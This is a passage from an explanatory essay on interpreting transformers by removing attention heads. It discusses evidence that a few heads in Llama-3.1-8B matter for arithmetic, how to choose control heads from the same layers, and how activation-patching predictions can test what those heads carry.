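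That total would also rise if the same connections became stronger or weaker, so it doesn't measure movement alone. But Chen and colleagues report that other components replaced many of the critical ones. A map of heads made before recovery training may therefore be out of date afterwards. Maps of whole layers may stay accurate for longer, since the layers critical for maths stayed the same through several kinds of later training.

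### The best case for locating a task in its heads

Defenders of head removal can accept most of these objections and still argue that it gives better evidence than the alternatives, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) do in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. An attention map shows only where a head attends, and a model can sometimes give the same answer with very different attention. Removing the head shows whether its output makes a difference. Kadem and Zheng consider selective damage, where one ability suffers and others don't, strong evidence of specialisation, but they acknowledge problems such as unnatural inputs to later layers and heads with several functions.

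The five GSM8K heads in Llama-3.1-8B are a good example. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* gives these changes in performance:

| Heads removed | GSM8K | Arithmetic | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five for GSM8K, set to zero | −40.6% | −60.2% | −1.0% on general tasks |
| Top five for GSM8K, set to their averages | −36.3% | −55.4% | −1.0% on general tasks |
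| Five random heads, set to zero | −6.0% | +0.9% | −0.2% on MMLU |

Five heads are about 0.5% of the model's 1,024, so heavy damage to the model can't explain the loss. The use of zeros to replace the heads' outputs can't explain it either, because using averages gave similar results. These heads probably don't supply something every task needs, because removing them had little effect on general tasks. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a layer profile alone.

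The position of the important heads fits at least two explanations. The heads might help to calculate, or they might only copy numbers from the problem, as retrieval heads do. Either would explain why pruning hurts arithmetic even more than GSM8K. The result also comes from only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, so it is stronger evidence about how that model does arithmetic than about arithmetic in general.

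The most convincing accounts also explain what each part contributes, as the step-by-step account of GPT-2's name task does. The layers where the heads lie are a minor detail in such an account. Researchers can use it to predict what should happen when any one step fails, and others can check the prediction.

### What would support a claim about processing

A strict double dissociation would rule out the possibility that one task is simply more fragile, but Li and colleagues' scores don't require one. If removing some early heads hurts HellaSwag more than GSM8K, and removing some middle heads does the reverse, neither task's overall reliance on attention can explain both results. Scores on both tasks must also be well away from chance and from 100%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* gives an example in which arithmetic accuracy was 0.0%, so no ablation could have lowered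 it further. Measuring the model's confidence as well as its accuracy addresses this problem.

Randomly chosen control heads need to come from the same layers as the heads under test. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a good control for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier parts of a solution and are more common in late layers. For every layer that lost *k* receiver heads, the control removed *k* other heads from that layer, so the choice of layers can't explain any difference between the two conditions.

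The control comparison becomes difficult when a layer has too few non-receiver heads. If 60% of a layer's heads were receivers, the control removed the 60% with the least concentrated attention, so 20% of the layer's heads were in both groups. This overlap would understate how much receiver heads differ from the others.

Comparing important heads with random heads from the same layers tests whether those particular heads matter, but not whether their layers do. Testing the layers requires removing equal numbers of random heads from different layers, as Yin and Steinhardt did in an additional experiment. Position matters if removing random heads from the middle layers lowers GSM8K scores much more than removing random heads from elsewhere. If only removing the selected heads has this effect, their position may be incidental.

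Results should also hold across several training runs and model families. Testing one model on more questions gives a more precise estimate for that model, but it can't show whether a separately trained model would use the same heads. The number of separately trained models therefore matters more than the number of questions when making a claim about a kind of task.

Finally, researchers should choose the heads on one set of examples, state what they expect, and test it on another. The most informative predictions concern which wrong answer the model will give. Suppose a few heads seem to matter for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is 6. A researcher could replace their outputs with those from (6 + 4) − 3, where the answer is 7. Different ideas about the heads then predict different answers:

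| What the heads carry | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The total in brackets | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| The number to subtract | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| The finished answer | 7 |

General damage would not easily explain an answer of 4, because 4 isn't the right answer to either sum. If the same heads produced the predicted answer across many sums, we could reasonably say they carry the total in brackets, whichever layer they are in.
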